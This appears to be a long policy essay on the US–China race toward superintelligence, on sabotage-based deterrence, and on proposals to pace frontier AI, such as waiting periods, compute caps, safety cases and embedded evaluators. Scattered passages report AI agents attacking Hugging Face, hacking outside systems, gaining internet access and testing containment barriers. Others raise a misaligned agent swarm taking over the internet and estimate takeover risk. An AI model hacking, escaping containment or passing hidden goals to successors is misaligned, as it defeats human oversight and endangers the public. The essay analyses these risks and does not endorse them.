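MAIM's success depends first on detection. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that this proposal assumes outsiders can recognize dangerous progress and interrupt it before anyone builds a system smarter than people. Satellites can see a large data center but not a new algorithm. If AI had made research ten times faster, a rival that found out three months late would have missed what used to be two and a half years of progress.

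Hendrycks and colleagues answer that most AI companies are easy to spy on, and that one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack would be enough to get in. They add that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that check a project without revealing its secrets. Spying of this kind relies on poor security, which Aschenbrenner wants the United States to fix as soon as possible. If American laboratories became impossible to penetrate, rivals would have to judge them by their buildings and electricity use, and might assume the worst. Inspections are more promising, but a state that agreed to them would already have accepted something close to a treaty.

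States would also have to know which projects would provoke an attack. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that nobody is sure where states' red lines on AI lie, or whether companies and scientists would be lawful targets in a war. A nuclear test is a single event, but AI improves in many small steps, and no single step may seem worth a war. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree in advance on the stages of escalation and distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. That distinction is hard to draw when a company uses the same kind of model in the same data centers to serve customers and to do AI research.

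Threats to attack data centers also risk escalation. A threat to bomb an American or Chinese data center may not be credible, because both countries have nuclear weapons, but if it is, somebody may one day carry it out. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that hostile acts well short of war could turn a minor crisis into a major one without the usual stages in between. Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing this danger by improving cyberattacks, so that states need not use missiles, and by placing large data centers far from cities.

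Hendrycks and colleagues observe that AI training is unpredictable, which helps to keep sabotage covert. But a state that blames bad luck for a failed training run will not be deterred from trying again, and a state that wrongly blames a rival may retaliate for an attack that never happened.

Sabotage could probably delay a project, especially if its security was poor. The case that it would produce a stable peace is much weaker, because both sides would have to detect the same dangers and interpret each other's attacks correctly. Sabotage also would not stop a company from losing control of a system that no foreign government had considered dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put most of their hope in cooperation and say only that carefully designed deterrence might help.

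### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Nuclear weapons are a good analogy for states' fears about superintelligent AI. Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. The United States attacked neither country, so fear of a rising rival does not always lead to war. Spies passed secrets from the Manhattan Project to Moscow, and the American monopoly on the bomb lasted only four years.

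Aschenbrenner draws a different lesson from this history. He says the United States used its nuclear lead to build an international system against the spread of the bomb, offering peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to build one, and should do the same with superintelligence. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968, when five countries already had nuclear weapons, and the United States negotiated it with the Soviet Union, so the precedent supports cooperation between rivals at least as well as dominance by one of them.

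Nuclear deterrence also lets a state wait safely. If neither side strikes first, both survive, and the more destructive a war would be, the stronger the reason for restraint. Tan shows this by changing the payoffs so that a state that does not strike gets 0. With the same numbers as before, raising the cost of war from 20 to 100 raises the prize needed to justify a first strike from 6.25 to 26.25. In the AI race, by contrast, a state that waits may still suffer from its rival's accident.

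Missiles are also easier to count than an AI's abilities are to measure, and AI, unlike missiles, has everyday uses in places such as offices and hospitals. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 could keep each side vulnerable to the other's missiles because it limited defenses that the other side could see. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding against fortified data centers, but it would not restrict software or research.

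The greatest difference between a bomb and a superintelligent AI is that the AI could have goals of its own. Before the first atomic test, scientists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and calculations put the real risk below that. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 per cent risk for an AI race, which is 50,000 times Compton's limit, and no one can yet calculate the true risk.

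Even so, one example of Cold War cooperation may apply to AI. The United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues argue that states have the same reason to share alignment methods. But unlike permissive action links, which did not make warheads more powerful, a method that makes an AI follow instructions reliably may also make it more useful to an army.

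## Whether the United States and China are racing to superintelligence

People who argue for racing usually assume that a rival is racing too, or soon will be. The United States and China compete in AI, but that alone does not show that either government is trying to build superintelligence first.

### What would count as a race

Two states are racing to superintelligence if both governments are trying to get it, and each speeds up or takes less care because it fears the other will get it first. Evidence of a race could come from what the governments say they want, what they spend, what they keep secret, and how they react to each other.

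Stated aims are weak evidence of a race, since leaders boast and a government would not announce a secret project. Heavy spending may only mean that companies expect many customers. Secrecy is stronger evidence, because a state that expected a decisive advantage would try to keep its methods from its rival. The best evidence would be a state taking a risky or expensive step in response to something its rival had done, such as dropping a safety rule or starting a crash program.

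### What the United States says and does

The most explicit American call for a race to superintelligence came in 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which only advises Congress. Rendall and colleagues quote its proposal for a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission described AGI as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what most writers call superintelligence. It also wanted long-term government contracts for AI and data-center companies, and top priority for AI in defense supplies.

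In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, describing it as comparable in urgency to the Manhattan Project. The mission gives national laboratories AI tools and data for research in fields such as fusion and biotechnology, so it is a plan for using AI in science rather than building superintelligence.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race* and calls for unchallenged American dominance in technology. Its measures are mostly industrial, such as faster permits for data centers, exports of American AI to allies, and fewer regulations. The plan also supports research on interpretability and control, and government testing of advanced models for security risks. A country could carry out all of these measures without believing that it was racing to build superintelligence.

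Trump's own statements in 2026 were more combative. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Later that month he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he also preferred not to work with China on AI because, in his view, a country in the lead should not open it up to others.

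It has since become harder to tell what American officials mean by superintelligence. According to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and gave regulators 60 days to define the new term. An official who promises American leadership in "super intelligence" may now mean chatbots or factory software, so the promise is no longer good evidence that the government wants a system far beyond human ability.

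Most of the money for AI in the United States comes from companies. Four of them announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. By comparison, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, has a budget of $10 million, according to the historian Niall Ferguson's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026). Several American companies openly aim to build superintelligence, so there is an American race to build it, but the government is mostly removing obstacles for them.

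The US government has not protected the development of superintelligence as it would protect a new Manhattan Project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report urging it to do so, says that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. The Pentagon has also labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would have strong reasons to settle its dispute with one of the two or three companies most likely to build it.

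The best evidence of racing is Trump's decision in May 2026 to postpone an order under which companies could voluntarily submit advanced models for federal review before release. Ferguson recounts that Trump postponed it at the last moment, saying that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful models 30 days before release. The rivalry with China seems to have delayed and weakened a safety measure, although Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had also opposed the order for his own reasons.

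### What chip exports reveal

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. These export controls are the strongest American action against Chinese AI, and they cost American firms sales in a huge market.

The controls have been inconsistent. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, then allowed them again that summer. In December it announced that it would license the much more powerful H200. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, called that decision "nuts," according to *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls*, published by Brookings.

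Brookings defended the decision by arguing that AI progress had leveled off. It said strict controls make sense if superintelligence is close but otherwise mainly drive Chinese customers to other suppliers. The advances of 2026 have overturned that premise, so the same reasoning now favors stricter controls. The administration tightened its restrictions just before Trump met Xi Jinping in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new restrictions among the strains on US-China relations.

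The US government would be unlikely to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China if it believed that the first country to build a superintelligence would dominate the world. The sales fit much better with ordinary commercial rivalry, in which a government weighs Nvidia's income against the help the chips give a competitor. China's conduct also suggests commercial rivalry. In 2025 its officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chips, partly to build up Chinese chipmakers, whereas a government racing to superintelligence would have wanted every chip it could get.

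### What China says and does

In 2017, the Chinese government set a goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state research institute, calls faster AI development a strategic question for the country in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (2026), an article for the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*. In *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (2026), a survey for the same journal, Guo, Jia and colleagues place China in the first tier of AI and say it has reached a "critical window".

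China's plans concentrate on using AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. Its targets are for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. China could meet these adoption targets with models no better than today's. Marxism Research Network quotes Xi as telling officials to rely on China's own strength and "highlight application orientation".

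In July 2026, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai by calling AI a new engine of growth. He said AI should be like a fine horse that runs both fast and steadily, and that its development should be a symphony of nations instead of one country's solo. The state broadcaster's website sets out these comparisons in *联播+丨面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (2026). The speech was partly diplomacy, since China was launching an AI cooperation organization with 29 founding members and offering developing countries 5,000 training places.

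Liu and Tan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Authority*, argue that China pursues AI less out of a desire for global dominance than out of "inward-looking self-actualization". They base this on Chinese political traditions, which can help explain how leaders justify a policy but are weaker evidence of what leaders would do if superintelligence seemed within reach.

Chinese companies also spend far less. In February 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for AI and cloud computing over three years, and later said it would spend more. The four American companies' total for 2026 alone is about twelve times Alibaba's original pledge. Chinese companies also make some of their best work public. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns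 in training), for anyone to download. A state seeking a decisive advantage would be unlikely to let its rival have such a model. However, openness is also a good way for a company that is behind to win customers, and it might end once the company caught up. Alibaba already keeps its most powerful model closed.

### Chinese companies and self-improving AI

Some Chinese company leaders have more ambitious goals than those in the state's published plans. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, November 2026) reported that the AI company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist had called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

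*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tsinghua University, ByteDance and other institutions, proposes five levels of autonomy for self-improving AI. The technology outlet 爱范儿 describes the paper in *号称人类造的最后一个AI要来了，刷屏全网的RSI是什么* (2026) and expresses some suspicion that the industry is selling fear along with its products. The outlet points out that a model that merely checks its own answers does not qualify as self-improving.

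Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but mostly not superintelligence. Wu's speech is an exception, and the distinction may not last if self-training works. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie says self-improving AI will require international cooperation to keep the world safe. The same company can pursue the technology and ask for limits on its dangers, as several American companies do.

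Chinese developers have long published little about safety. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to September 2026, which found a published safety report for only 3.6 per cent of them. Recently Tencent released an 81-page safety document with outside evaluations, and DeepSeek paid a third party to test whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control. These companies may simply have faced little pressure to publish earlier, so the lack of reports doesn't show that fear of America made them careless.

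### The *Qiushi* article

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, *Qiushi* published an article warning about an "intelligence explosion". It said that an AI might come to pursue aims its makers never intended, and that humanity might not survive the result. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

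The warning matters because the Party uses *Qiushi* to tell its members how to think about policy. Western supporters of racing have often assumed that China's leaders would ignore loss of control or fail to understand it. The article makes that assumption harder to defend. The warning is also consistent with *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, a Chinese policy document from September 2026 that lists loss of control as a risk.

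The article did not call for slower development, and some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Its central term, 智能爆发, is also open to interpretation. Some Chinese readers understand it as a looser "burst" of intelligence, whereas 爱范儿 translates I. J. Good's original idea as 智能爆炸, literally an explosion. *Qiushi* had also published articles with a far more competitive tone earlier in the year. In September, a notice on its website, *《求是》发文探讨人工智能引领科研范式变革* (2026), advertised one on how China could use AI to achieve "asymmetric" overtaking in science.

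Chinese officials may also mean something different by control. Chen Yixin, who heads the country's main intelligence agency, reportedly warned that AI could be an immediate threat to the Party's hold on power (The News International, *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party*, 2026). *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) likewise treats China's pursuit of AI as inseparable from keeping the Party in charge. A government with this fear has a good reason to avoid building a machine that nobody can command. But it might be satisfied with an AI that avoids forbidden topics and obeys officials in ordinary use, which would be little evidence of how a superintelligence would behave.

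### How far apart the two countries are

Epoch AI, a research institute, compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the most capable American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

If the length of task that models can complete doubles about every four months, roughly the recent pace in METR's measurements, a model seven months behind can handle tasks only about 30 per cent as long. For example, if the frontier model could complete 27-hour tasks, the model behind it could complete eight-hour ones. The gap in ability can therefore grow even if the gap in months stays the same.

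Zhou Li, in *从技术变革到全球治理* (2026), argues that the gap between American and Chinese AI kept narrowing during 2026. His main evidence is Kimi K3, which came fourth among 189 models in a July ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. But a rank doesn't measure the gap in months, since the models above Kimi K3 could be slightly better or much better.

Estimates also depend on which abilities people test. Zhou notes that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of reasoning about software flaws, beating Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anyone judging by that test alone would put China ahead. Broad indexes are a better guide to general ability, though they too can overstate the ability of a model trained for their benchmarks.

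Comparisons of public models probably understate the American lead, because American companies have more powerful models that they have not released. A Chinese company that publishes its best model soon after training will look closer to the frontier than it is. Chinese companies can also train their models on the answers of American ones. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with huge numbers of Claude's answers. A company that depends heavily on this method can catch up quickly but will find it hard to move ahead, because it needs a better model to learn from.

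The gap in computing power is wider and harder to measure. In 2025, Epoch found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the capacity of the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China 15 per cent. Its data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and owners in China have good reason to hide what they have. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that favors chip controls, estimated that the United States would have a 21- to 49-fold advantage in chips made during 2026, assuming no exports or smuggling.

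These ratios differ mainly because Epoch counted machines already in place, whereas the Institute for Progress counted a single year's new chips under a condition that no longer holds because of the H200 licenses. Neither ratio measures how much computing power goes into building better models, since companies use much of it to serve customers. American capacity is also divided among rival companies, so none can use all of it.

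Electricity might eventually matter more than chips. Zhou writes that many people in the industry now see power supply as the tighter limit, and China adds generating capacity much faster than the United States. For now, the gap in computing power could become more important than the gap in models. If AI takes over AI research, computing power will determine how many artificial researchers a country can run and how many experiments they can do. China might copy an American model within months but still run far fewer copies of it.

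### What Trump and Xi agreed in Washington and Shenzhen

Trump received Xi in Washington in late September 2026, and they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November during a summit of Pacific economies. Both governments spoke of keeping AI safe, but their accounts differ:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on AI (September) | A new channel for discussing risks and benefits, with a follow-up in November | The leaders held "in-depth discussions" on AI |
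| The name (September) | Both sides will say "super intelligence" | China "respects the U.S. formulation" |
| Limits on AI (November) | The leaders agreed to "some joint guardrails" | The countries should communicate more, coordinate and prevent security risks |
| Military use (November) | Humans must stay involved in decisions | AI should always remain under human control |

The September entries come from a White House fact sheet quoted by ABC News and from the Chinese foreign ministry's statement in *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The American claim about the name goes further than the Chinese statement, because China said it respected the U.S. choice of words, not that it was adopting them.

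The channel is the most definite result. It gives officials a way to raise an alarm but does not require either country to limit anything. The two governments had already held talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, without announcing any agreement. The day after the summit, Trump said he would rather not cooperate with China on AI. His remark does not cancel the channel, but it suggests that he intended it for a narrow purpose.

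In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". Trump's two positions are compatible, because two countries can agree on limits without accepting a worldwide regulator. But he gave no details, and Thorbecke notes that the official Chinese record has only one line about AI. BigGo Finance reports that the leaders talked about superintelligence without defining it.

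The military agreement is also vague. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Thorbecke quotes him as saying that AI should "not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". That wording could permit autonomous weapons in smaller operations. Either version would be broader than what President Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. No published text defines involvement or specifies who would check it.

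*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes two friendly leaders who had settled little about export controls on chips. The meetings made a race somewhat less likely by getting officials to talk about a shared danger, but neither country gave up anything that would help it win.

### Whether talk of a race helps to cause one

In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI as a race for strategic advantage could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. People who believe in a race may see safety work as a delay and cooperation as foolish. Ó hÉigeartaigh later called the supposed contest for superintelligence "the most dangerous fiction", arguing that there was little evidence that China was sprinting towards it. Rendall and colleagues, who cite his work, also find that China does not yet appear determined to race.

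The Manhattan Project is a good example of the danger. Scientists who had fled Europe urged the United States to build an atomic bomb before Nazi Germany did. By 1942 the German army had concluded that it could not build one in time for the war, but the Americans did not know this. When they found out in late 1944, they continued the project, even though fear of a German bomb had been the reason for starting it.

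Some people who warn about China also profit from the warning. Ferguson describes Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The fund had raised more than $125 million in a year and argued that AI rules would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". That argument could still be correct, but it deserves more scrutiny because its backers would save money if others believed it.

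American talk would cause a race only if it also changed Chinese behavior, and there is little evidence that it has. In *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”* (2026), Mei Yang interprets Trump's change of name as a sign that the United States is turning AI into a project of national strategic competition. If Chinese leaders came to agree, they might start a project of their own. But *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* reports that the scholar Jiang Yuhao responded to the same order by complaining that AI had brought few productivity gains outside the technology industry. The rhetoric has had a clearer effect in Washington, where it helped weaken the review order.

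Ferguson thinks the race is real. He sees one "barely controlled" contest between companies and another between the superpowers, which is why he wants an arms-control agreement. Plenty of evidence of rivalry does not depend on what anyone calls it. China announced its goal of leading in AI in 2017, before most of today's talk of superintelligence. American chip controls have damaged Chinese companies, and both countries' armed forces want better AI. Beijing would still have reason to distrust American politicians even if they stopped using the word "race".

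Much of the disagreement over whether the United States and China are racing comes from not specifying the goal. The two countries are competing hard for economic and military advantage, and fear of China has already weakened American safety policy. American companies are trying to build superintelligence, and a few Chinese companies have begun to describe similar aims. But there is no good public evidence that the Chinese government has a crash program to build superintelligence, and the American government's chip sales and loose security suggest that it does not expect the first superintelligence to decide the outcome of the rivalry.

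This could change quickly. Leaders who come to take superintelligence seriously may become more cautious, as the *Qiushi* article suggests, or decide that they must have it first, as Aschenbrenner expected China to do. Analysts interviewed for CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) fear that the competition could drive humanity "off a cliff". How each government describes the other therefore matters most while neither has committed to a race.

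Even a real race would not always justify neglecting safety. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the outcome so little that it is unclear whether they would help or hurt the United States. This is plausible for audits and incident reports, which take a small part of a developer's time and money. It is much less plausible for a long pause, during which Chinese companies could close a seven-month gap.

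## How companies and one country can slow down on their own

A company can slow its own work, and a government can slow every company under its laws. Neither needs a rival's consent, though both have to worry about losing their lead. In 2026, people at the leading AI companies began to call for such slowdowns, and some of the companies took small steps toward them.

### What the employees asked for

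In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might advance AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They also wrote that competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment.

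In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a later count of 1,224 signatories and points out that the statement asks for preparations, not for a slowdown now. Some signatories wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a personal comment calling for coordination to slow the race. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

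Pacing means continuing development at a chosen speed rather than pausing it. The policy writer Anton Leicht supports the idea in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), but complains that nobody knows what it would mean in practice. This vagueness lets opponents misrepresent what supporters want and lets supporters promise benefits that may never arrive.

### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

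In 2023 he saw little sense in a slowdown, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that models can deceive people and attack computers, he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom's advice to pause late rests on similar reasoning.

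Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first.

In his November essay, Amodei turned to legislation. He wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use. He also wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He thinks a federal law should leave states free to be stricter in most areas, and that companies that obey it should still be liable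 for harm they carelessly cause. He still rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable.

The essay also announced two voluntary steps. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. The company had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims were to secure the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

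### How other leaders responded

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would adopt them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for them. He also postponed OpenAI's public share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions", as Zachary Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The delay removes one source of commercial pressure, but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

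Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed that development needs to slow down. Demis Hassabis had said in January that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Both statements are endorsements, and no single company can meet Hassabis's condition.

President Trump resisted new safety rules and did not want a slowdown, as his remark about not "putting on brakes" shows. He preferred that companies police themselves, and on 29 September he got six of them to sign a document describing how they would do it.

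### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's new official name for AI in general, so the accord is not about machines far beyond human ability.

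The accord calls for four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and should keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
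3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". It does not limit how fast a company may develop AI, so Gan's model implies that it would not slow the race. The accord does say that laws might eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

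The fourth layer could still matter. Basu recounts that, on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A sufficiently independent board committee that heard such warnings directly could have overruled the executives.

By the end of November, the leaders' positions were as follows:

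| Leader | Committed to | Only endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Embedded evaluators, a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, the accord's checks | A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, limits on speed across the industry, coordination with China |
| Altman | Embedded evaluators, a later share sale, the accord's checks (through Brockman) | Slower development, federal safety standards |
| Musk | The accord's checks | Slower development |
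| Hassabis | The accord's checks (through Pichai) | A pause, if all competitors pause |
| Trump | No limit on AI development | Self-policing by companies |

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behavior, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

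Frontier training at OpenAI now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models keep testing the barriers. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

Companies made these pauses to fix things that had gone wrong. The pauses show that a leading company can stop for almost two weeks without its rivals' agreement, but not that it would stop for months. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have developers share the burden. When a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause and notify the others, who would pause related research. They would resume only after analyzing the danger and putting precautions in place. In the simplest version, all of this is voluntary, and developers comply because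 of public pressure.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company, with desks, badges and company laptops. Anthropic had proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that developers be required to publish regular risk reports and engage independent evaluators. Under Amodei's September plan, the evaluators would also look at the training process and check whether the company was keeping its promises. Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators.

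Evaluators can make a company's limit believable to rivals, which is the benefit Fudenberg and Koh saw in them, but they don't impose limits themselves. The main drawback for the company is that it gives up secrecy, and it also has to accept that the evaluators may report something embarrassing.

### Safety cases

A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a model will not cause serious harm or escape control. Companies that pace development this way must convince outside auditors before deploying a model, and must stop until they have answered the auditors' objections. A model with a strong case can go ahead at once, so in principle the delays apply to the more dangerous models.

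The auditors could also use a numerical limit on risk. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* calculates one for the scenario that Gan borrowed, in which full-speed development has a 75 per cent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. In that scenario, good regulation lowers the chance to around 40 per cent while the United States stays ahead of China. For three leading companies, the group puts the corresponding limit at roughly a 1 per cent risk of takeover per company per month. At that rate, their combined risk would reach 40 per cent in about 17 months.

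This limit is very lax by the standards of other industries. The US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, and 1 per cent a month is about 14,000 times that hourly rate. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the figure is high but thinks even this limit could be hard to meet, because a fast-moving company would need plans for events such as a model being much more capable than expected.

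The method depends on somebody being able to judge the argument. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), published on the AI Futures Project's blog, argues against relying on it now because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to use their own judgment under heavy pressure to approve, and companies might carry on as before with the auditors' approval. An auditor could also favor one company over another without anyone being able to prove it. Even perfect judgments about deployment would not stop a spy from stealing a model that the company had decided not to use.

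Westover compares the method to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The AI Futures Project had itself called safety cases its best guess at the ideal long-run system, but warned that they needed more preparation than simpler rules. So the disagreement is mostly about what to do first.

### Waiting periods

During a waiting period, a company can sell its newest model but can't use it to help build the next one. Amodei suggests that the law start with 60 to 90 days and let an agency lengthen the period substantially. In July, the AI Futures Project suggested about nine months, and Westover would accept six months as a stopgap.

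To check compliance, auditors have to see what models are doing inside a company and decide whether it counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible with some trial and error. Safety research and monitoring would be the difficult cases, because a company might want to exempt them and could use them as cover for other work.

The company loses the extra speed its newest model would have given its researchers. This loss is small when each model is only slightly better than the last, and it grows as AI improves faster, so the rule has most effect when speed is most dangerous. People who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming have little reason to object, because they expect the rule to change little. The public also sees each model before it starts working on its successor, and the company has more time to notice if the model is trying to pass its own goals on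 to that successor.

### Caps on computing power for research

A cap limits how much of a company's computing power can go into making models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), each company logs every job on its chips and classifies it as capability research or something else. Usage on different chips is converted to a common unit, an independent auditor verifies the totals, and the company publishes them. In their example, a company spends 64 per cent of its computing power on capability research and 19 per cent on serving customers. Under a tighter limit, capability research falls to 19 per cent and serving customers rises to 51 per cent.

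The company gives up research speed but can earn money with the freed chips. Safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research because much work is both. Larsen and Dean count mixed work as capability research. The AI Futures Project's July proposal would instead make companies publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The proposal reserves at least 70 per cent of computing power for outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, which leaves at most 5 per cent for everything else.

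A company could get around this by having an outside firm generate training data, or by training on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would forbid both. Raising the share of chips that serve customers to 100 per cent would amount to a pause, since none would remain for training.

A cap on the share of computing used for research also allows more research as a company buys chips. If the company's total computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, cutting research from 64 to 15 per cent of it reduces research computing only for about a year, after which it is back to its original amount. The company stays about a year behind where it would have been, but its research computing grows as fast as before. Westover suggests a firmer cap, fixed at 10 per cent of what companies spend on computing at the end of 2026.

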